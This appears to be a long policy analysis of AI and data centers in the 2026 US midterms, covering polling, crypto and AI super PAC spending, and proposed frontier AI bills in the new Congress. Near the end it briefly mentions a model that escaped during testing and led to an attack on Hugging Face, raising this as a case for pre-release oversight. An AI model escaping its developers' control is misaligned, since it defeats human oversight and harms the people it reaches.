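Exit poll interviewers ask people who have just voted about their choices and reasons. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the 56 percent figure from Time, and Reason gave the two answer categories from NBC's results. The sample was probably very large. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists about 79,500 respondents, and PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. The similar sizes suggest that the news organizations shared one poll. Fewer people may have answered the data center question, since ABC's tables show that some questions went to only about half the sample.

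Buchanan said at the webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" in Cygnal's poll, but Mills's report does not give the sample size, the interview dates or the full question. The poll probably used the same format as the firm's earlier ones. In Cygnal's *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), 1,500 people gave their top concern on November 5 and 6, 2025. Inflation and the economy came first with only 23 percent.

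The number falls mainly because respondents can name only one issue. The difference in wording explains little of the gap. Cygnal's answer option was AI, while the exit poll asked about AI data centers, but NBC's October question was also about data centers and only 3 percent chose them.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that 100 voters each care about seven issues, and that data centers are among the seven for 56 of those voters. If voters rate every issue separately, data centers score 56 percent. If each voter may name only one issue and picks it at random from the seven, data centers score 8 percent (56 ÷ 7). Real voters do not pick at random. If nearly all of them care more about prices or Trump, data centers can score close to zero, even though 56 percent still consider them important.

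The exit poll and NBC's poll can therefore both be right. Anyone who considers data centers the country's most important issue would presumably also call them a crucial or major factor. If the two samples were comparable, about one in 19 (3 ÷ 56) of the voters who called data centers crucial or major would have named them the most important issue.

Both formats can mislead. A voter can call every issue "major," and the answer does not show which side the voter took or whether the issue changed their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

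Asking voters for a single top issue can hide the effect of data centers. Reason pointed out that someone who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill may answer "the cost of living". A post-election poll by Hart Research for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, provides some evidence of this. Voters in battleground districts blamed AI data centers more than any other factor for worsening energy prices, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

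### Whether voters want AI regulated

Few people in Cygnal's poll voted because of AI, but many wanted the government to act on it. Buchanan said respondents ranked AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and pharmaceutical companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Because the question presupposed a crackdown, the answers are better evidence of which industries people distrust than of which laws they want.

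Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quoted results from CNBC's October poll for supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Nearly 55 percent of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. The majority answer allows for regulation but does not require companies to stop and wait for it.

The clearest hint about who voters want to write AI rules comes from Tomorrow Together's polls, in which a block on state AI laws worried voters more than data centers did. But the group was looking for an effective advertisement. Voters who dislike a ban on state laws without federal rules to replace them might still accept a strict federal law that overrides state laws.

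### Differences between the parties

Democrats are more hostile to data centers than Republicans, but neither party's voters want to live near one. In CNBC's poll, 63 percent of all voters opposed an AI data center nearby and 13 percent supported one. Democrats opposed one by 80 percent to 4, while 24 percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican supported one. Even MAGA supporters opposed a data center within 10 miles of their home, by 40 percent to 29.

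Parks (2026) reported in *Data center popularity low across the political spectrum* that opposition to data centers grew among voters of every political leaning between January and July. Concern about AI's environmental effects rose less evenly across parties. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that Democrats accounted for much of the increase.

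The local votes did not clearly follow party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the Newsweek panel that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that restricted data centers. That fits the polls, though a town's vote total cannot show how its Republicans voted.

Members of Congress are more divided over data centers than their voters are. Newsweek scored every sitting member from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI subjects. Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on data centers, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

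### What a vote on data centers can show about AI rules

A vote to keep a data center out of town is weak evidence of support for rules on AI models. Many of the objections would apply to any large, loud industrial site that uses a lot of water and power, and data centers also run online services unrelated to frontier AI. In CNBC's poll, more MAGA supporters opposed a nearby data center than supported one, yet they preferred continued AI development to a pause by two to one.

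Scott Wiener holds the opposite combination of views. He wants courts to be able to stop a company's AI development, but he opposed a national data center moratorium. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the panel that some parts of the country want the investment and that a national ban would be a mistake.

A local data center ban has little direct effect on what AI companies build. A developer shut out of an Ohio town can train the same model in another state without testing it any more carefully. Laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead put duties on the developer, wherever its computers are.

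Voters turned down the jobs, investment and tax revenue that the industry had promised, which suggests they did not trust it. Persily thought that wider anxiety about AI had affected how people saw data centers, and he linked that anxiety to an older distrust of social media companies. If he is right, some of the people who voted against data centers would probably support rules on AI models too, but the election results cannot show how many, or which rules they would support.

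### Did AI decide races for Congress?

Several writers concluded soon after the vote that opposition to AI had helped Democrats win. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with contributing to some of their victories, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) argued the same. Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, pointed to a surprise Democratic win in New Jersey's 2nd district. Supporters of this view could also cite Annie Andrews, who built much of her South Carolina campaign around "Data Center Darline", and the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All three had taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

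Newsweek tried to measure the effect. Of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated by the morning after the election, 13 (about 87 percent) had scored as AI boosters. That share needs to be compared with the share among Republicans who kept their seats. If the two are about the same, a member's position on AI made no difference. The Senate figure is weaker still. Newsweek included three of the five defeated senators in its 60 percent figure, but only two had booster scores. It counted the third, Darline Graham, because of the AI money spent on her race.

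Climate Power's poll offers better support because it measured a change. In August, neither party had an advantage on data centers among voters in battleground districts. By election day, Democrats led on the issue by 21 points. The same voters agreed, by 56 percent to 20, that Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. That 56 percent is unrelated to the exit poll's figure.

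Advertising may have caused some of the shift. Climate Power's memo cited $311 million spent on ads that mentioned AI data centers, $234 million of it by Democrats. The total is almost four times what AI super PACs spent, according to Molly White's count. However, the poll comes from a group that wants Democrats to act on data centers. Voters who turned against Republicans over prices may also have come to prefer Democrats on other subjects.

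Voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every issue except immigration (Knox 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy 2026) described Democratic voters as united against Trump but divided over which issues mattered most. The Democrats' lead on data centers was therefore one of many, and they might have won the same seats without it.

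The exit polls also linked opposition to data centers with voting Democratic. CBS News (2026) reported that people in Ohio who opposed a data center in their community voted for Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who unseated Senator Jon Husted. But Democrats oppose data centers more than Republicans do, so this pattern would appear even if the issue changed no votes.

Democrats who put data centers at the front of their ads tended to do worse than those who did not, according to an analysis cited by Reason. Before the election, strategists from both parties had told the New York Post that the message was performing poorly. Reason argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats less to attack. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, grew more skeptical of data centers before the vote and still lost. Campaigns may also have used these ads mostly in difficult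 races, where any Democrat would have done worse.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer concluded that AI did not decide most people's votes, and the Newsweek panel's evidence suggests the same. Mamo said the voters he heard felt that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control, but were not angry about one specific thing AI had done. That mood could have helped the party out of power everywhere, but it would not show up as a vote about AI.

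Hashim made an exception for some local races, where the evidence is stronger. Disputes over proposed data centers helped drive incumbents out of office in several Minnesota towns, according to MPR News' *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns* (2026). A proposed data center can be the biggest decision before a town council, while a vote for Congress also involves prices, the war in Iran and the president.

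## Why most crypto and AI money in close races backed losers

Leading the Future copied its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, and in 2026 the strategy worked poorly for both. Crypto super PACs spent more than twice as much as AI super PACs on the congressional elections, but their biggest target, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, won back a Senate seat.

### Ohio in 2024

The crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz are the chief backers of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, according to *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026).

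In 2024 Brown was a prominent critic of crypto and chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which handles much of the legislation the industry wants. Fairshake spent $40.1 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, according to The Nation (2026). Brown lost, and White recalled that the network almost immediately announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

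After that election, the advocacy group Stand With Crypto counted 261 supporters in the new House and 17 among the winners of Senate races, Fortune (2024) reported. In July 2025 Trump signed the Genius Act, which set rules for stablecoins, crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Members of Congress who opposed the industry now had to wonder whether it would try to unseat them next.

Fairshake's money probably did not cause Brown's defeat. He lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, so he did much better than his party's presidential candidate. But the threat of similar spending worked on other politicians as long as they believed in it.

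The crypto industry's power had limits even before the 2026 election. In September, the Clarity Act, a broad bill on crypto markets, fell far short of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate, according to *Issue 110* (White, 2026). Most of the opposition came from Democrats.

### Ohio in 2026

Brown ran again in a special election for the seat that JD Vance had left to become vice president. His opponent was the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted. The crypto industry spent more on this race than on any before it. Crypto groups spent more than $40 million supporting Husted and another $24 million opposing Brown, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

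Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report with a lower figure of $55 million, which probably covers only Fairshake. The larger total also includes the Digital Freedom Fund, a separate crypto super PAC backed by Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss.

Other Republican groups spent even more. The Senate Leadership Fund put $95.6 million into the race and Elon Musk's America PAC put in $9.7 million, Gil reported. Crypto money was a little over a third of what these groups spent, mostly to keep Brown out of the Senate.

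The Associated Press called the Ohio Senate race for Sherrod Brown on election night (Jackson, 2026, *Democrat Sherrod Brown defeats GOP's Jon Husted in Ohio Senate race*). The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, considered his return a major setback because he may shape how Democrats approach the industry (EconoTimes, 2026, *Brown's Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says*). He will have to defend the seat in 2028, so the industry could try a third time to defeat him.

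### How safe seats raise a win rate

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races, or 92 percent. The count includes primaries. White divided the races by how close they were expected to be:

| Type of race | Wins | Races | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favorite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
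| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Her categories add up to two fewer wins and one fewer race than Fairshake's count, which barely changes the overall win rate. Fairshake's candidates were expected to win in four fifths of the races. If the network had lost every competitive race, it could still have reported a win rate of 80 percent.

Safe races are also cheap. Suppose a super PAC spends $60 million on one close race and loses, then spends $150,000 on each of 19 certain winners. It has won 95 percent of its races, but less than 5 percent of its money went to the winners. Crypto groups spent similarly in 26 seats, putting about $150,000 into each, according to White. That came to about $3.9 million, or 2 percent of the industry's total. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had backed losers.

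The network chose its House candidates cautiously. White (2026) noted in *Issue 111* that all 32 were incumbents, that all but four were in safe seats, and that the network had dropped several reliable allies who faced difficult races.

According to Citation Needed's *Elections*, the tracker behind White's figures counts a group's goal as achieved when a candidate it supported wins or one it opposed loses, even if the money made no difference.

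Crypto and AI groups followed the same pattern when White combined them. Her totals on election day, which include primaries, were:

| Type of contest | Contests | Spending | Average per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 44 | $179.9 million | $4.1 million |
| Backed a likely winner | 20 | $25.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Backed a safe winner | 105 | $43.9 million | $0.4 million |
| Backed an underdog | 2 | $0.7 million | $0.4 million |

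Most of the contests were safe, but 72 percent of the money went to competitive ones, so a group can cite whichever fact suits it.

### The close general elections

According to White, crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive general election races called by the morning after the vote. She reported that the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

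The $28.3 million seems to include money for safe winners. Added to the $74.7 million, it makes $103 million, but the groups had spent only $92.4 million on competitive general elections. Gil also gave the $74.7 million as a share of all $112 million in general election spending. White's chart of the results shows that $74 million of the $92.4 million, or 80 percent, was spent on losing campaigns, which leaves at most about $18 million for the winning side of the competitive races.

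Democrats won two races called later, in Michigan's 4th district, where Fairshake had supported the Republican incumbent, Bill Huizenga, and in Montana's 1st, where Leading the Future had helped Aaron Flint. Those two losses bring the total to 11 in 14 races, not counting California's 34th district, where both finalists were Democrats, and Arizona's 1st.

Fairshake spent $58.6 million on the races it lost in Ohio, Michigan's 4th district and Wisconsin's 1st. Ohio accounted for $55 million of that and Wisconsin for $1.9 million, which leaves roughly $1.7 million for Michigan. Adding the Michigan money would raise the losing total only slightly, to about $76 million. The Montana money probably went to the primary.

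More than four fifths of the money spent on losing campaigns went to the Ohio race. Outside Ohio, the groups spent around $12 million on losers in close general elections, less than the $13.5 million that Fairshake spent on the winning side in Nebraska. The claim that most of the money backed losers therefore depends on Ohio, but the groups lost most of the races even when Ohio is excluded.

AI groups accounted for little of these totals. They had spent about $7 million in the nine losses White listed on November 4, some of it in primaries, and more than half of the total was in South Carolina. AI groups had mostly avoided contested general elections, where crypto groups lost so much. About 49 percent of the crypto groups' spending went to such races, if White's few underdogs are included, compared with the 5 percent Sledge found for AI groups.

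### Nebraska

Fairshake's one success in a competitive general election was in Nebraska, where it backed the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, who sits on the Banking Committee and had voted for the Clarity Act. His independent challenger, Dan Osborn, had also spoken positively of crypto, so the industry was supporting a proven ally more than opposing a critic.

Ricketts won by 6.6 points. "As the biggest spender in the Nebraska Senate race, we’re proud," Fairshake's spokesman Geoff Vetter told Lang and Price.

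Some evidence supports Vetter's view. In 2024 Osborn lost to Nebraska's other Republican senator, Deb Fischer, by 6.7 points. Two years later, in a much worse year for Republicans, the margin was nearly the same. Fairshake's attacks may have kept Osborn from making the gains that Democrats made elsewhere.

But Osborn was an independent, and voters angry with Republicans may have been less willing to turn to him than to a Democrat. Other candidates took about 6 percent of the vote in 2026, and some of those votes might otherwise have gone to him. He also faced a different opponent this time, Ricketts, a former governor. The race is the strongest evidence that Fairshake's money worked, but it is only one race.

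### A Democratic year and mostly Republican candidates

The simplest explanation for the losses is that the groups backed Republicans in close races, and Democrats won most of those races. On this explanation, the losses resulted from both the groups' choice of candidates and a national swing they did not control.

In 2024 crypto groups spent about $10 million on each of two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan and Ruben Gallego of Arizona, to help them win Senate seats. In 2026 they spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election, and mostly on Democrats in safe races. Of the industry's $170.5 million, $125.5 million helped Republicans. If the groups had divided their money in close races between the parties as they did in 2024, they would have backed some winners whichever party did well.

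One way to separate the swing from the effect of the money is to look at Republicans in close races whom these super PACs did not help. Citation Needed lists races in which crypto and AI companies and executives gave directly to candidates but no super PAC in its database spent anything. The list includes three Republican incumbents in races rated a toss-up or leaning Democratic, and all three lost: Senator Dan Sullivan of Alaska and Representatives Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York.

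Republicans also lost the governor's races in Ohio, Texas and Iowa, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). In all three states, crypto groups had backed the Republican who lost the Senate race on the same ballot.

Primaries are another useful comparison, because both candidates usually belong to the same party and a national swing cannot decide between them. White's later totals for crypto money in competitive contests, including a few underdogs, were:

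| Contest | On winners | On losers | Share on winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries and runoffs | $30.8 million | $17.9 million | 63% |
| General elections | $13.5 million | $69.5 million | 16% |

Candidates backed by the industry won primaries in both parties. They included Andy Barr, a Republican who won a Senate seat in Kentucky after crypto groups spent nearly $8 million on his primary, and Adrian Boafo, a Democrat in Maryland.

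The rows differ as they would if party decided the general elections, but Ohio dominates the second row. Fairshake itself backed the loser in three of its four competitive general elections, and a group that picked sides by tossing a coin would back at least three losers in four races about 31 percent of the time (5 ÷ 16).

### What advertising can achieve

A super PAC's ads may gain votes for a candidate who still loses. Husted, for example, might have lost by more without the $64 million. A win isn't proof that the ads helped either, because groups often back candidates who are already ahead.

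The economist Steven Levitt tried to avoid this problem in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes in the U.S. House* (1994). He compared House races in which the same two candidates ran against each other more than once, so their personal qualities stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. He found that spending had a very small effect on the results.

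Ohio allows only part of such a comparison, because Brown faced a different opponent in each race. Crypto groups opposed him both times and spent about 60 percent more the second time, yet he lost the first race and won the second. The national mood had also changed between the races. The results suggest that the new opponent and the change in mood mattered more than the extra money, but they don't show how much effect the money had.

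Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. They found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels.

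Most of those experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits to voters' homes. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, compared neighboring counties in different television markets, where viewers saw different numbers of ads. Airing more ads than an opponent won votes, and the effect was larger in races for Congress and state offices than in presidential races.

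These studies suggest that a super PAC gets more for its money in a primary than in a Senate race already full of ads from both parties. A small effect can still decide a very close race, but it is unlikely to save a candidate when voters nationwide are shifting toward the other party.

The findings offer another reason crypto money did better in primaries: party loyalty limited what the ads could do in November, even before the swing to Democrats. White's totals fit both explanations.

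### Whether voters disliked the donors

Many voters distrust the technology industry, as the polls and the data center votes showed. That distrust could have hurt the candidates the industry supported, but only if voters knew about the support.

In the Illinois primaries in March, crypto and AI super PACs paid for ads that were mostly about fighting Trump and supporting liberal policies and only occasionally alluded to their industries, according to Fortune (2026). Opponents and reporters made the money an issue anyway.

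Illinois provides some of the better evidence for a backlash, because the candidates were competing within one party. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, in the Democratic primary for the Senate, but she won by nearly eight points. Crypto groups also failed to stop two Democratic House candidates, despite spending $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in Illinois and $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert in Florida.

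White wrote at the time that voters might be rejecting the money, or that the groups might have chosen strong opponents. In her view, November "brought a clearer answer". But the general elections were a poor test of how voters felt about the donors, because most of the candidates who lost with crypto money were Republicans. If dislike of crypto were widespread and strong, the industry's candidates should also have lost most competitive primaries, but they won most of them.

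Disclosing who funded an ad can weaken its effect. In an experiment by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), people who learned who had paid for an attack ad were more supportive of the candidate it attacked. Candidates clearly hoped for a similar effect in 2026. Some progressives won Democratic primaries after attacking their opponents' crypto ties, Lang and Price reported. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress and governor ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis cited in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

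The number of ads reflects what campaigns expected to work. To test whether it did, researchers could compare voters who heard about the donors with similar voters who did not. They could also check whether Husted did worse in areas where people saw more of the crypto ads than in neighboring areas where people saw fewer. Because a national swing would affect both areas, this comparison would help separate it from a reaction to the ads, which should be stronger where people saw more of them.

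Brown himself treated the donors as a factor in the race, but not the main one. His victory message, *Thank you, Ohio!* (Brown, 2026), listed Big Tech with insurance companies, drug companies and Wall Street, and did not mention crypto. *Sherrod Brown wins Ohio’s 2026 U.S. Senate election* (Zuckerman and Tobias, 2026) attributed his win to his emphasis on affordability.

### Opposing money and weak candidates

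Spending by rival AI groups explains few of the losses. The big networks rarely opposed each other in a general election, and the main exceptions, such as North Carolina's 1st district, involved modest sums. Money from Democratic donors and party groups could have mattered much more.

Gil's Ohio figures cover the groups that helped Husted but not the money that helped Brown. The fairest test would compare all the advertising on each side, week by week. Opposing money would be a good explanation if the industries' candidates mostly lost where Democrats had more ads, but not if they lost at the same rate where they had more ads themselves.

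Some of the Republicans may also have been weak candidates. Husted had been appointed to the Senate. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, had survived an impeachment trial before he beat Senator John Cornyn in the primary. Darline Graham of South Carolina was the sister of the late senator Lindsey Graham and had never held office before.

But strong candidates lost too. Susan Collins, who had represented Maine in the Senate since 1997, lost her seat. Greg Abbott, who had been elected governor of Texas three times, lost on the same day Paxton lost his race.

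A weak candidate should get fewer votes than others from the same party on the same ballot, so a first test would be to compare Husted's vote with that of the Republican who ran for governor of Ohio. This could not show whether voters disliked Husted or his donors, because either would lower his vote without affecting the other Republican's. Polls taken before and after the crypto ads began would help separate the two.

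The available evidence suggests that the groups backed losers mainly because they chose Republicans in an election that swung to Democrats. This explains why they lost in states with very different candidates and amounts of technology money, and why Republicans without that money also lost. The other causes may have changed the size of a defeat or the result of a very close race.

### Did the spending backfire?

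Campaign money fails if the candidate it supports loses anyway, and does harm if it leaves the candidate or the donor worse off than if nobody had spent it. Several articles after the election used the word "backfired" without distinguishing the two.

Gil used it in the headline of his article for Gizmodo. He compared the industries' biggest spending with the results in Ohio, South Carolina, Maine and Michigan, and acknowledged Nebraska and several less competitive races as exceptions. His comparison is good evidence that the money failed, but it does not show that any candidate lost votes because of the spending.

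In These Times made the stronger claim that rejecting Big Tech's money helped candidates win. The writers lead Make the Road Action, whose canvassers knocked on hundreds of thousands of doors in places including Lansing, Reno and Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley. More than 77 percent of the voters they surveyed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about data center growth. The writers heard directly from voters, but they had also campaigned in these races and had reason to think their message had worked.

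By their count, about half of the incumbents who took Palantir's money lost, including six of the eight who received the most from its executives. But donors often give most to incumbents in trouble, who are more likely to lose with or without the money. A comparison with equally vulnerable incumbents who took nothing from Palantir would make the figure more informative.

The article also reported that Leading the Future had pulled back because it feared its support would hurt candidates. But the article is unreliable about the network. It said that two donors, Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale, ran the super PAC, but Josh Vlasto heads it. It also got Brockman's title at OpenAI wrong.

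The case that industry spending backfired was strongest in New York, where Alex Bores gained support after Leading the Future attacked him. Piper declared the attack a failure the day before Bores lost the primary, under the subheading "The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI".

There is better evidence of harm to the crypto industry's relations with Democrats. By mid-November its lobbyists were trying to rebuild them but were meeting what Politico called a "wall of resentment". People in the industry were arguing about whether the super PAC campaign had been too aggressive. Jaret Seiberg, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, wrote that the result was "souring the political environment for crypto".

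Crypto groups spent about $79 million trying to keep Brown, Stratton, Ford and Gilbert out of Congress, but all four will serve there, and their party will control it. Shomari Figures of Alabama, whom the industry helped elect in 2024 and then opposed, will also be in the majority. Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's leading critics, is expected to chair the Senate Banking Committee (crypto research regulation lab, 2026, *8 questions I'm watching right now*).

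The spending did not cause all of this. Warren would be in line for the post in any Democratic Senate, and Democrats had blocked the Clarity Act before the election. But the industry will need some Democratic votes for any new bill, and it has given several Democrats a personal reason to vote against one.

Industry representatives described the election differently. Vetter cited the win rate and Nebraska, and said that members of Congress could "protect consumers and American jobs or fight progress". Stu Alderoty, Ripple's chief legal officer, said before the results that crypto's position had improved enormously in two years, though he expected Democrats to investigate Trump's crypto businesses.

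White thinks Fairshake has lost much of its power to frighten politicians. It still has the money to try again, though. Grigera Naón put the crypto groups' funds at about $260 million, which would leave them about $90 million after the election.

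## What the new Congress could do about AI

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 3, 2027, but Trump will remain president until January 2029. Without his agreement, they can investigate AI companies and stop bills that override state laws, but they need his cooperation or dozens of Republican votes to regulate the companies. By December 4, members had published three detailed proposals for regulating frontier AI. The sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress.

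### What Democrats can do without Trump

The biggest immediate change is that Democratic leaders will control the House schedule from January, so they can bring AI bills to the floor and keep preemption off it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Supporters of preemption could try to bypass House leaders with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 members sign it. Even if Republicans win both of the undecided Louisiana seats, they would need 43 Democrats to sign. In the Senate they would need 16 Democrats to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. But the administration can continue its campaign against state laws without Congress, for example by supporting companies that challenge them in court, as it did with xAI in Minnesota.

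Democrats can also hold hearings and subpoena testimony and documents without Republican votes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) predicts many more hearings and subpoenas for the chipmaker Nvidia once Democrats take over. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced hostile questions from both parties in early December about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China.

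Congress could subpoena information that AI companies do not have to publish. In October, the advocacy group ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A committee could demand the same information without a new law. However, a subpoena covers only the company and the material it names, while a law could require every large developer to keep reporting.

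A company that refuses a subpoena can delay an inquiry for months or longer. Congress can refer the refusal for criminal prosecution, but Trump's Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. White House documents are even harder to get, because the president can claim executive privilege. Companies have more reason than the White House to cooperate, because the committees investigating them may also write their rules.

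Annual spending bills give Democrats some leverage, although Trump has to sign those too. Congress could bar the Justice Department from spending money on cases against state AI laws, a method it has used since 2014 to protect state medical marijuana laws. Trump would have to accept the condition or veto money that his own administration needs. But if neither side gave in, parts of the government would shut down, and Democrats may not want to risk that over AI.

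### The votes an AI law needs

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The table assumes that all members vote, that every member of the Democratic caucus votes yes, and that Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
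| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If Democrats win both runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans for an override.

The 60-vote rule is a smaller obstacle than the veto. A bill that Trump supported would very likely attract four Republican senators, while a bill he vetoed would need 67 votes anyway. A simple majority of the Senate could abolish the rule, but Democrats would gain little by doing so, because Trump could still veto bills they passed without Republican support. Budget reconciliation, the procedure Republicans used for the 2025 budget bill, also avoids the 60-vote rule, but it covers only taxes and spending, and the president can still veto the resulting bill.

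An override looks unlikely. A quarter of Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans would have to defy a president of their own party. Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, on a defense bill. Senate Republicans were willing to protect state AI laws in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause from a larger bill, but imposing new duties on companies over Trump's objection would be much harder for them. Trump could also let a bill become law without his signature by taking no action for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session.

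Democrats may not all vote the same way either. Representative Scott Peters of California supported an AI bill in July partly because it would set uniform national standards instead of leaving the rules to the states, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. House leaders could lose 42 Democratic votes and still pass a bill without Republican help. In the Senate, a bill would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who voted no.

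### How the three bills developed

The bill Peters supported was the first version of the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23 with two other Democrats and two other Republicans. It contained the frontier AI rules from the 269-page draft they had released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the U.S. House of Representatives, lists Obernolte as the lead sponsor.

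Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on November 19, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new bill, but Trahan says they are still talking.

That same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

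The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
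| Safety requirements | No binding federal standards | Approval before release | Binding federal standards |
| Power to block | Government can block dangerous models | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary can block dangerous models |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

### Testing and blocking models

MONITOR differs from FRONTIER mainly in who has to act before a release. Under MONITOR's licensing system, a developer must wait for approval, so a slow or undecided regulator delays the model. If the government can block a release but does not have to approve it, the developer can release the model before a slow regulator acts. The July version of FRONTIER allowed the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders against a developer if there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section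 by Section* (2026). Proving that a catastrophe is imminent could be difficult for a model that is not yet widely used.

A license for release would also come too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and before its release, though the model could still escape during those tests.

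Outside testers may depend on the companies they check, especially if a few large developers provide most of their work. The July FRONTIER bill asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on whether the testers were independent of the industry. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had argued for independent monitors inside AI companies, and he wanted a law requiring all companies to accept them. The SAFE AI Act would avoid dependence on private testers, but the government would have to recruit people whose skills AI companies pay very well for.

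Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, limit how fast models' capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Scott Wiener wants Congress itself, rather than a regulator, to cap the computing power used for such work.

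### Penalties and liability

The July version of FRONTIER set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost a company $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The US attorney general and the attorneys general of states that opted in could seek the fines.

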